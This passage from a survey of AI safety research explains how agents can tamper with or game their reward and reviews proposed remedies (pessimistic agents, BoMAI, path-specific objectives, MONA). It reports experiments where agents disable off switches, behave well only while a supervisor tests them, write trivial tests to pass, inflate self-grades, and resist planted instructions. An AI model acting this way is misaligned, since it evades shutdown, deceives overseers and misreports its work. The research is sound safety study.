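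Even if Turner is right, the reward channel may not be safe. Pope remarks that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to stop people from using it to change the AI's values. So an agent that cared only about putting away trash could interfere with its reward even if it didn't want reward.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid the problem: imitation learning, quantilisation, inverse reinforcement learning, myopia and risk aversion. Cohen would prefer developers to use only imitation learning. An imitator predicts what a person would do and does it, so it has no reward to protect. No person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an obvious prediction error. Other safety researchers are less confident in this argument. Imitators are also unlikely to exceed human ability, so developers may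 not settle for them.

A quantiliser that chooses among the better actions a person might take could achieve more than plain imitation. But in a slightly new situation, an imitator has to assign some probability to actions that no person would take, because it cannot rule them out. If it assigns one of them a probability of one in a million, an agent that picks from the best trillionth of the imitator's behaviour may well choose it. Cohen suggests an imitator that asks for more demonstrations when it is unsure.

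A similar ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent infers a goal from a person's behaviour. The person may have acted to achieve something in the world, or to have human-like actions entered into the agent's machine. An agent that adopted the second explanation would take control of the machine to ensure that such actions continued to be entered. Cohen allows that agents might initially find this explanation less plausible than the corresponding explanation of reward.

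A myopic agent cares only about its next few rewards, so an experiment takes up a larger share of the time that matters to it. Cohen finds it hard to imagine a takeover by an agent that looks one hour ahead, but he worries about how far designers could safely extend the horizon. If the agent maximises reward until a timer goes off, it may try to break the timer. Designers should therefore consider how long that would take, which may be much less time than taking over the world.

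### Acting on the worst plausible world-model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, turn risk aversion into a precise design. Their agent has a set of world-models and updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. At every step, it takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a setting β. From this set, M_β, it derives its policy:

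π_β = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M_β} V_ν(π).

V_ν(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π if model ν is correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent judges each policy by its lowest V_ν(π) across the models in the set.

Suppose the agent has three models and must choose between a familiar plan and a new one, such as seizing control of the camera.

| World-model | Probability | Value of familiar plan | Value of new plan |
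|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected reward chooses the new plan, which has an expected reward of 0.816, against 0.672 for the familiar plan. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.75 considers only model A and also chooses the new plan. With β = 0.95, the agent considers A and B. The worst case is then 0.7 for the familiar plan and 0.1 for the new one, so the agent keeps to the familiar plan. With β = 0.97, it considers all three models and values every plan at 0, so it hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

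The agent also defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. If this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor acts. Without this rule, the agent would rarely learn that anything new was safe.

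Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent's candidates include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, while the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Designers can choose the set of world-models to suit a given class of events. For any event in that class, some value of β then makes the probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause it arbitrarily small.

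Pessimism has this effect because the agent's set of models can include one that matches the real world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward from then on. Before the event, no evidence can distinguish this model from the truth, just as no evidence can distinguish the box from the camera before someone holds up the paper. If β is high enough to keep the model in the set, any plan that causes the event has a very low worst-case value. The pessimistic agent therefore avoids causing the event, whereas an ordinary agent that couldn't tell the two hypotheses apart would experiment.

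The required β depends on the event, so designers who cannot name the disaster they fear have to err on the side of pessimism, which probably means more work for the mentor. The theorem also doesn't rule out the mentor causing the event. The agent needs far too much computation to be built, and the proofs guarantee only that it will perform as well as the mentor, although Cohen expects the agent to do better. He is encouraged by RAMBO, a practical method by Marc Rigter and colleagues that trains one network to earn reward and another to model the environment as pessimistically as the past data allow. He thinks it plausible that a scaled-up version could be both safe and superhuman.

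### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines myopia with physical isolation. Its agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent can only print text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the room's only door ends the episode.

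BoMAI maximises only the total reward for the current episode, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m. It cannot affect anything outside until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of those rewards. Gaining power over the outside world therefore could not increase its total, even if it knew exactly how to do so. BoMAI can still learn from every earlier episode, because limiting the rewards it maximises does not limit the data it learns from.

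In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions so that BoMAI can learn from them. The probability of such an episode is

p = min(1, η × IG),

where IG is the information that BoMAI expects to gain from it and η is a constant. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum over all episodes. Before each episode, BoMAI expects to gain at least p × IG, which is at least p²/η. It starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to gain. A probability of 1/i in episode i would satisfy the theorem, for instance, and would mean about seven mentor episodes in the first thousand and fourteen in the first million. They also prove that BoMAI's reward per episode eventually at least matches the mentor's.

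The safety argument has a gap, because BoMAI plans with whichever world-model it finds most probable, and that model may be wrong. It might predict, for example, that the current rewards depend on what the operator does after leaving, and such a model could fit all past data. To exclude such models, Cohen and colleagues use a prior that favours models needing little memory, and they assume that any accurate model with this outside dependence needs more memory than the true one. They then prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1 as the prior penalises memory more steeply. The theorem doesn't limit how many episodes this takes, so BoMAI could seek outside power in the meantime. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), by the same three researchers, returns to the danger of agents that seek power over their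 own reward.

BoMAI may still manipulate the operator, because it gains from any text that persuades the operator to enter a high reward. Cohen considers this bad but not disastrous, because BoMAI gains nothing from what the operator does later. But BoMAI also has no reason to avoid causing harm outside the room. If the most persuasive answer is a plausible but dangerous design, the operator may build it after leaving the room.

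The room also has to be sealed in practice. Cohen proposes detectors that end the episode as soon as information might leak, and he thinks a secure room is probably achievable. Sealing the room would limit BoMAI's usefulness, because its work could reach the outside world only through what the operator had understood.

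## How the incentive criteria have been used in safety analyses

BoMAI is designed so that no causal path runs from the agent's actions, through the world outside its room, to a reward it is still maximizing. Researchers have also applied the path test to systems closer to the ones people use, such as recommenders, language models trained on ratings, and programs that write code. They usually draw the diagram, find an unwanted path, and look for an objective or training method that removes it.

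### Recommenders that change their users' opinions

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues analyse a system that chooses posts for a user and maximises clicks. Its designers want posts that suit the user's interests. They don't want the system to use polarising posts to make the user click more predictably. Before choosing, the system observes a model of the user's original opinions. Its choice then affects clicks along two paths:

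posts → clicks

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

The influenced opinions lie on a path from the decision to the utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on them. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no path leads from the posts to them, so the system has no such incentive on them.

Suppose the system shows two posts, either both calm or both angry. At first the user clicks a calm post with probability 0.5 and an angry one with probability 0.4. Reading one angry post raises the probability of clicking the next angry post to 0.9.

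| Posts shown | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if the user's opinions had not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Two calm posts | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Two angry posts | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

A system that maximises clicks shows the angry posts. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for *predicted* clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The user's influenced opinions then no longer affect the system's utility, and it shows the calm posts. The change reduces clicks by 0.3 in this example. If the user's tastes changed for unrelated reasons, the system would keep serving the old ones, at least until somebody updated the model.

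Whether the redesign works depends on what the prediction model has learned. If its training data came from people who had just read angry posts, it would predict 0.9 for the second angry post, and the system would again earn 1.3 for the angry pair. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. The path test cannot check whether the model was trained this way, because the diagram has a "predicted clicks" node in either case. Regular retraining on users whom the system has already influenced could also restore the incentive, through the kind of hidden dependence that *Discovering Agents* identifies.

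### Ignoring the effects of an action along chosen paths

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this remedy into a general method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to rank them. An asset's price may also be delicate, because deliberately moving it can be illegal. The physical implementation of a reward function is another example.

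The method splits the state into a delicate part Z and a remainder S. The designer picks a default action ā and a policy π for the agent's later steps. The agent then values an action a at

U_{π, Z_ā, a},

which is the total reward if a has its normal effects on S while Z develops as it would have after ā. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses a similar counterfactual to test whether influence through a variable would matter. Here the counterfactual is part of the objective, so influence through Z cannot matter. In the graph of this objective, no path runs from the action to Z.

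To calculate the value, the designer needs an estimate of how Z would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy where possible. A rougher method is to use a rule for how Z usually changes, or to assume that Z stays constant.

In the first experiment, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge the person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state, which the objective treats as unchanged. The last column of the table deducts 11 points for barging, a penalty that the agents do not observe.

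| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with one action in ten random | Takes the long path unless it has barged by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent gives up nine points of reward to leave the person alone, but its objective does not penalize a person being in the river. The agent therefore takes the short path if the person falls in or if it pushes them in by mistake.

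The other experiment simulates recommenders with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users return more often if they click, and all users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful ones, which favours recommenders that have made their users predictable. Farquhar and colleagues instead scored each recommender as if its users' preferences had followed a baseline. Over 100 runs, this slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 percent to training time.

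The method did not stop the simulated users from drifting. Even random recommendations changed them, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They know of no general way to prove stability. They also show that several earlier designs are versions of their method. For instance, current-RF optimisation holds the reward function fixed, and counterfactual reward functions simulate a safe policy. Those designs therefore also need stability, although the papers proposing them did not state this requirement.

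Experiments alone cannot reveal these path-specific effects over more than one step, because nobody can observe a world in which the action changed S but left Z on its default course. A designer therefore needs a simulator or extra assumptions about causes. The posts still affect the user in the real world, because the path is absent only from the model used to calculate the objective.

In an Alignment Forum post on reward hacking and causal models, Ward, Everitt and colleagues compare the path-specific method with an impact measure, which penalises a system for moving the user's preferences away from a baseline. This penalty gives the system an incentive to keep the user from developing new interests, since these would count as impact. A path-specific agent has no incentive to cause or prevent new interests, so it also does nothing about echo chambers that form as a side effect of good recommendations.

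### How learning algorithms respond to interruption

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that whether a robot learns to avoid being stopped by its supervisor depends on the learning algorithm, even when the robot, the task and the reward are the same.

They extend the Markov decision process with a rule

P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that the agent actually carries out action a in state s when its policy is π. The rule can represent a supervisor's interruptions, a filter on dangerous moves or a damaged motor. It may depend on the whole policy, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

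Langlois and Everitt represent the rule in an influence diagram as a variable that the learned policy may respond to. The diagram allows two kinds of incentive. An adversarial state incentive favours policies that lead to states with less interference, for example by disabling an off switch. An adversarial policy incentive favours policies that avoid triggering the interference, for example by looking harmless under inspection.

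Suppose a robot must cross a corridor to earn 10, and a supervisor halts it there half the time, which leaves it with 0. It can disable the off switch first at a cost of 1. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as the reward plus the *highest* estimate among the next actions:

R + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′).

If we ignore the discount, Q-learning assigns a value of 10 to entering the corridor, because moving forward earns 10 whenever the robot does move forward. Disabling the switch first is worth 9, so the robot does not disable it. An algorithm that averages over what actually happens in the corridor assigns a value of 5 to entering it, so it disables the switch.

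Sarsa, a related algorithm, replaces the maximum with the estimate for one particular next action. Langlois and Everitt point out that this can be the action the policy chose, which gives "Virtual Sarsa", or the action the agent carried out, which gives "Empirical Sarsa". They also studied evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn more reward. They tested all four algorithms on two small grids. In one, the agent can disable an off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random.

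| Algorithm | Adversarial state incentive possible? | Adversarial policy incentive possible? | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two columns show a drawback of algorithms that ignore interruptions. They also ignore damage to themselves, because both change the agent's actions in the same way. An earlier study attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is following. That explanation does not hold, because Virtual Sarsa learns about its own policy and still ignores the off switch.

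A third experiment separates the two incentives. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and 10 percent of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. The average rewards below follow from these values.

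| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour attempted in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended this way. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well only when the supervisor is testing it. Empirical Sarsa avoids the supervisor but doesn't disguise itself, because its estimates account for interference with later actions but not with the current one. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents with the lowest reward arguably the best of the four, since they make the flaw obvious to the overseer.

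The diagrams here describe the problem that each algorithm solves, which may differ from the world the agent is in. This usefully corrects any analysis that draws the world and assumes the agent in it maximises reward. However, the results come from the update rules, and the diagrams mostly classify them. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent keeps a table of estimates and tries every action in every state infinitely often.

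The result also depends on how the programmer records an interruption. If the action is logged as "halted", the interruption doesn't lower Q-learning's value estimate for moving down the corridor. If it is logged as "moved forward" even though the robot stayed put, Q-learning treats moving forward as an action that often fails, and disabling the switch becomes worthwhile. A designer can get good behaviour on both grids by recording interruptions as changed actions and drunkenness as part of the environment. This works only when the interference depends on the action the policy chose, and not on the rest of the policy.

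### When a person's judgement lies on the path

For a language model trained on people's ratings, Ward and colleagues draw the basic diagram as

behaviour → rater's judgement → feedback.

A rater has to see an answer before rating it, so the answer can influence the rater's judgement, which determines the feedback. The graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on that judgement, even if the exchange consists of a single answer. For example, a summary that sounds credible but leaves out key points can earn a good rating.

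One proposed remedy is scalable oversight, in which a helper system advises the rater, for instance by pointing out an error in the summary. This adds a path:

behaviour → helper's advice → rater's judgement → feedback

The original path remains, so the system still has an incentive to deceive the rater, and it now has an incentive to deceive the helper too. Ward and colleagues add that the helper and the system might collude. The scheme relies on the helper criticising the system as sharply as it can, but both might do better by manipulating the rater together. That could happen even if each cares only about the current step, provided the helper reasons about how its general policy affects what the system learns to do.

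Interpretability tools give the rater a different kind of advice, based on the computations inside a network. If the network's internal activity counts as the decision, the diagram admits an incentive to fool the tool by obscuring that activity. To decide whether it counts, Ward and colleagues use the experimental definition of an agent described earlier. If raters rewarded different behaviour, training would produce different internal activity, but the way behaviour follows from that activity would stay the same. Because the internal activity is what adapts, it counts as the decision.

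None of these schemes removes the path through the rater, and it is hard to see how one could while the rater still judges what the system does. Accurate and misleading answers both earn their ratings through the rater's judgement, so the path test does not distinguish between them. It also gives the same result whether the rater has an excellent helper or none. The test is therefore more useful for listing what a system might try to influence than for choosing between oversight schemes, where the important question is how much harder the helper makes deception.

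A path-specific objective could exclude part of the system's influence on the rater. The designer could treat the rater's preferences as delicate, but not the rater's view of the particular answer. The system would then gain from convincing the rater that an answer is good, but not from changing what the rater wants. Someone would have to separate preferences from views of particular answers in practice, and the system would still gain from giving misleading answers.

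### Optimising one step at a time

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a 2025 method from Google DeepMind, is designed to prevent a system from deceiving its overseer through multi-step plans, but it does not rule out deception within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step reward hack as an undesired, high-return strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

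Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for its immediate reward and for all the rewards that follow. MONA chooses the action a in state s that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a).

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The trainer lets the agent finish an episode, splits the record into single steps, and adds the overseer's estimate to each step's reward. It then applies a standard learning update to each step separately, so later rewards are never credited to earlier actions.

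An ordinary learner's causal influence diagram has a path from each action through every later state to every later reward. In MONA's diagram, the only utilities are the immediate reward and the approval, so by the path test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. It may still have one on the state its action immediately produces and on the approval.

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Suppose good tests and trivial tests both score 0.1, and the code then passes 60 percent of the good tests or all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training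 counts both rewards when it reinforces the choice of tests, so good tests earn 0.7, trivial tests earn 1.1, and the model moves towards trivial tests. MONA counts only the score for the tests themselves, which is 0.1 in either case, so training doesn't push the model towards trivial ones.

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, on 649 problems and with identical rewards for each step. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were exploiting the tests heavily. When asked for code that sorts a list, one agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on self-written tests but lower on separate tests that neither had written. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the experimenters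 had told the model it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

The camera experiment mentioned earlier uses a four-by-four grid with a hole and two boxes. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended result is one box. An agent can earn more by first pushing a box in front of the camera and then putting both boxes into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from Google DeepMind's released data and the best result from Heath's own agents, which received approval from a trained model.

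| Training | Episodes with reward hacking | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, so the overseer in effect knew the answer. This makes the second row weaker evidence than the programming experiment, where the overseer could not recognise the hack. But MONA also unlearned the hack when it started from a policy that always blocked the camera, so it did not succeed just because it never discovered the hack.

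The last row is difficult to interpret. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and it rarely completed the task, so it had little chance to learn to cheat. His learned approval also subtracted the predicted probability of hacking. Predicting this requires examples of the hack, whereas MONA is supposed to work when nobody can recognise one. Heath attributes the result to too little training and describes the work as a pilot.

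### What MONA gives up, and what its diagram assumes

The size of the performance loss is clearest in a third experiment. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agents averaged about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored higher by describing Welsh applicants favourably and English ones unfavourably, without naming either nationality, and then using the tone to decide.

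Here the lost reward came entirely from unwanted behaviour. In other tasks, MONA would also lose reward from good but surprising strategies such as AlphaGo's Move 37, and the size of the loss would depend on the approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the value of continuing optimally. If the approval equals the value of continuing as some expert would, MONA does at least as well as the expert and can do better. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and patch those systems' hacks.

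The proof that MONA removes the incentive is short, since an agent that ignores later rewards clearly has no reason to arrange them. The diagram's more useful contribution is to show why the approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by letting a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and using the result as the approval. The hack came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. The actual diagram then contained the path

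summary → frozen model's decision → approval,

and this path gave the agent a reason to hide the nationality in the summary, even though it was still optimising one step at a time.

Many convenient ways of producing approval bring back some of this dependence. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who consults a prediction market. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality might correctly forecast a high score without explaining why, and the overseer would then approve the hack. The safest overseers approve only actions that would help their own plan for finishing the task, which limits the agent to plans the overseers could carry out themselves.

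The method also depends on what counts as a step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. This takes only one step, so MONA does not prevent it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for deception by language model agents that work through long tasks, but the evidence for MONA in language models so far comes from tasks with two steps.

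### Giving an agent a diagram of its own task

Researchers keep finding new uses for the diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. A more practical use is to give the agent the diagram.

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language model draw a causal influence diagram of its task before it starts. The model calls functions to add nodes and arrows, and it labels each utility as helpfulness or safety. A program checks the diagram for errors such as cycles. The diagram is then added to the model's prompt as text, with instructions to identify the current stage of the task and reason about the consequences of each action. The model can revise the diagram after each step.

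In one test, a user asked a phone-controlling agent to share the most recent text message, which contained a verification code. When given an ordinary safety prompt, GPT-4o wrote that it should not share sensitive information but then shared the message. When given a diagram that included "privacy violation" as a utility, it asked the user for consent.

With the diagram, GPT-4o refused 80 percent of 35 risky phone tasks, about three times its rate with the safety prompt. Without revisions to the diagram, it refused 37.1 percent, because many of the dangers appeared only after the task began. Revision made almost no difference on 4,050 tests with harmful code, where the dangers were visible from the start. The refusal rate on these tests was 46.9 percent with the diagram and 30.8 percent with a safety prompt, and the attack success rate fell from 54.2 to 41.8 percent.

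The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. Some agents also completed fewer harmless phone tasks, partly because they asked permission before reading text messages. The method's protection against instructions planted in messages or posts varied widely between models. GPT-4o resisted seven of ten such attacks, up from one with the safety prompt, but Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted one, up from none. Hahm and colleagues found that the planted instructions sometimes led Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B to add wrong nodes to their diagrams.

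In causal influence prompting, the diagram works as a structured reminder to think about consequences. The method doesn't use the path test or change the model's training objective. Hahm and colleagues compared it with shorter safety prompts, but not with an equally long written analysis without a graph, so the benefit may come from the extra reasoning rather than the graph.

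## Whether trained systems interfere with their reward when they can

An incentive criterion can show that an agent would gain by interfering with its reward, but experiments are needed to determine whether a trained system actually does so. Most recent experiments use language models, which often work in the same environment as the files and tests that determine their scores.

In an early result, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Carson Denison and colleagues, 2024) found that training language models on tasks they can game can lead them to tamper with their own reward. The progression began with flattery, which is gaming, and ended with editing a reward file, which is tampering. However, the models had already learned that gaming earns reward, so the result does not show what a model without that history would do.

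*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, linked wider misbehaviour to reward hacking in the kind of training developers use for their products. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites both studies as evidence that reward hacking learned on some tasks can spread to unrelated ones. Neither result settles whether a model will take control of its reward in the first place when doing so would increase that reward.

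### Models that grade themselves

The simplest way to give a model control of its reward is to let it choose the number. Africa and Ting first prove that an agent should then stop being honest. Suppose one action always brings the maximum reward of 1, and honest work brings at most r on average, where r is less than 1. With a discount factor γ, always taking that action is worth 1/(1 − γ), as it was for the chess program that set its own utility to 1. Working honestly for one step and then doing whatever is best is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, whatever the discount factor. If r is 0.2 and γ is 0.9, the first total is 10 and the second is at most 9.2.

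They then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles in one sentence. In the main condition, the model graded each of its answers between 0 and 1 and received that grade as its reward. In a second condition, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of the answer. In a third, it did not grade itself.

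When Llama set its own reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the summaries scored about 0.05 on the outside measure. Without self-grading, the summaries scored about 0.20. On this task, self-assigned grades exceeded the outside scores by about 0.92 on average when the grades determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they did not. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to overconfidence, but the outside measure counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words would also score well below 1. The two self-grading conditions used the same prompts, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is better evidence of what control over the reward added.

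This is a very simple form of input tampering. The reward function takes the grade as its input, and after training the grade no longer depended on the quality of the answer. But the models did not have to discover anything, because the prompt asked for a grade every time. They also did not need to know that the grade was their reward. Whenever a model happened to give a higher grade, it received more reward, so training made high grades more likely.

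The proof implies that a model will inflate its grades, but not that its answers will get worse, since it can answer correctly and still give itself a 1. Mistral-7B kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and inflated grades as additive sources of reward. But correct answers earned nothing extra in that condition, so it seems more likely that Mistral could already do the arithmetic and training left this skill mostly intact.

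### Language models in the safety gridworlds

The AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, put the opportunity to interfere with reward in the agent's surroundings instead. Several of them track both the observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers intended. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted these environments to text and used them to test four language models from 2025.

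The Tomato Watering environment allows input tampering. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can use a bucket to make them all appear watered.

| Model | Intended reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Approximate maximum | 15 | 55 |

Three of the four models received more reward than they had earned, as one would expect if they used the bucket. None came close to the maximum observed reward, so they probably did not use it consistently. The prompt also left out the objective and the reward structure, so a model might have used the bucket without knowing what it did. One cannot tell from the scores whether any tampering was deliberate.

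Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored best in another environment, which tests whether agents avoid being interrupted, but its written reasoning shows that the score was misleading. The model mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect, walked onto it, and concluded when the shutdown came that it had picked the object up.

Boat Race tests whether an agent games its reward. The agent should complete laps of a track but earns reward for crossing arrow tiles, so it can collect reward by repeatedly stepping on and off the same tile. GPT-5-mini did this and averaged an observed reward of 9.4, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.1. GPT-5-mini's behavior is weak evidence that it was pursuing reward, since laps would have earned it more. Some models did poorly partly because they had not been told the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its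 intended reward rose from −9 to 22.

They also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments. Before training, these models scored near the bottom and showed no comparable gap between observed and intended reward. After training in Boat Race, the two larger models stepped back and forth, earning an observed reward of about 22 and an intended reward near 0. In Absent Supervisor, where a shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and an intended reward of about 25 before the computing budget ran out.

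Çağatan and Zhao attribute these results to a failure of exploration, in which a competent model immediately finds a nearby source of reward and never tries the alternative. They tried giving credit for individual steps, showing the model more of its past moves, and adding a small bonus for randomness. None of these helped, and a larger bonus made the output incoherent. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the outcome.

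The rewards suggest a simpler explanation. Completing laps earned Qwen3-235B-Thinking about 24, hardly more than the 22 from the trained loop, so a model that discovered laps would have had little reason to switch to them. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, notes that the shortcut in Absent Supervisor also scores higher on the reward being optimised. Better exploration would therefore not remove the reason to take it. The training runs did not include Tomato Watering, so they are evidence about gaming but not about tampering.

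### A tamper action that barely pays

Metoyer studied the opposite case, in which an agent can tamper but loses reward if it neglects the task in order to tamper. The agent is a small neural network in DoorKey, a grid where it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It also has three "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows over time and falls when the agent satisfies it.

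The agent's drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent receives the amount by which D has fallen. Over an episode of T steps, these payments add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75.

In some runs, Metoyer made an otherwise useless action reset all three needs to 0. This is input tampering, because the reward function takes the needs as its input. The action cannot raise the total above 0.75, however often the agent takes it.

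Reaching the goal earns a separate reward. The shortest route has a median length of 17 steps, which gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 17/640, or about 0.98. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total, so the best plan is to tamper once or twice and also reach the goal. In each of 200 sampled layouts, the best such plan was worth at least 1.46 with later rewards discounted.

The trained agents did not find this plan. Only 2 of 80 runs solved the task when the tamper action was available, compared with 71 of 80 runs with the same random seeds when it was not. In a second environment, 0 of 20 runs solved the task with the tamper action available, and 20 of 20 solved it without.

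The agents' behaviour was close to random, so their tampering does not show that they learned to wirehead. An agent that picked uniformly among its seven actions would tamper on 14 percent of steps. The trained agents tampered on 6 to 27 percent, depending on the settings. They picked up the key in most episodes but rarely opened the door, so Metoyer describes the result as a failure to learn the task. One possible reason, which the experiments did not test, is that near-random tampering already keeps the needs low and collects almost all of the available 0.75. These frequent rewards could then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal.

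Charging for the tamper action restored the task. The table covers one of the DoorKey settings.

| Cost of each use | Runs that solved the task | Median share of steps spent tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

Metoyer calculated that the best policy on a simplified grid stops tampering once the penalty per use exceeds about 0.011. Before the experiment, Metoyer registered a prediction that at a penalty of 0.1, 17 of 20 learning agents would still tamper at least once per episode and only 3 would solve the task. In the experiment, 7 tampered that often and all 20 solved the task.

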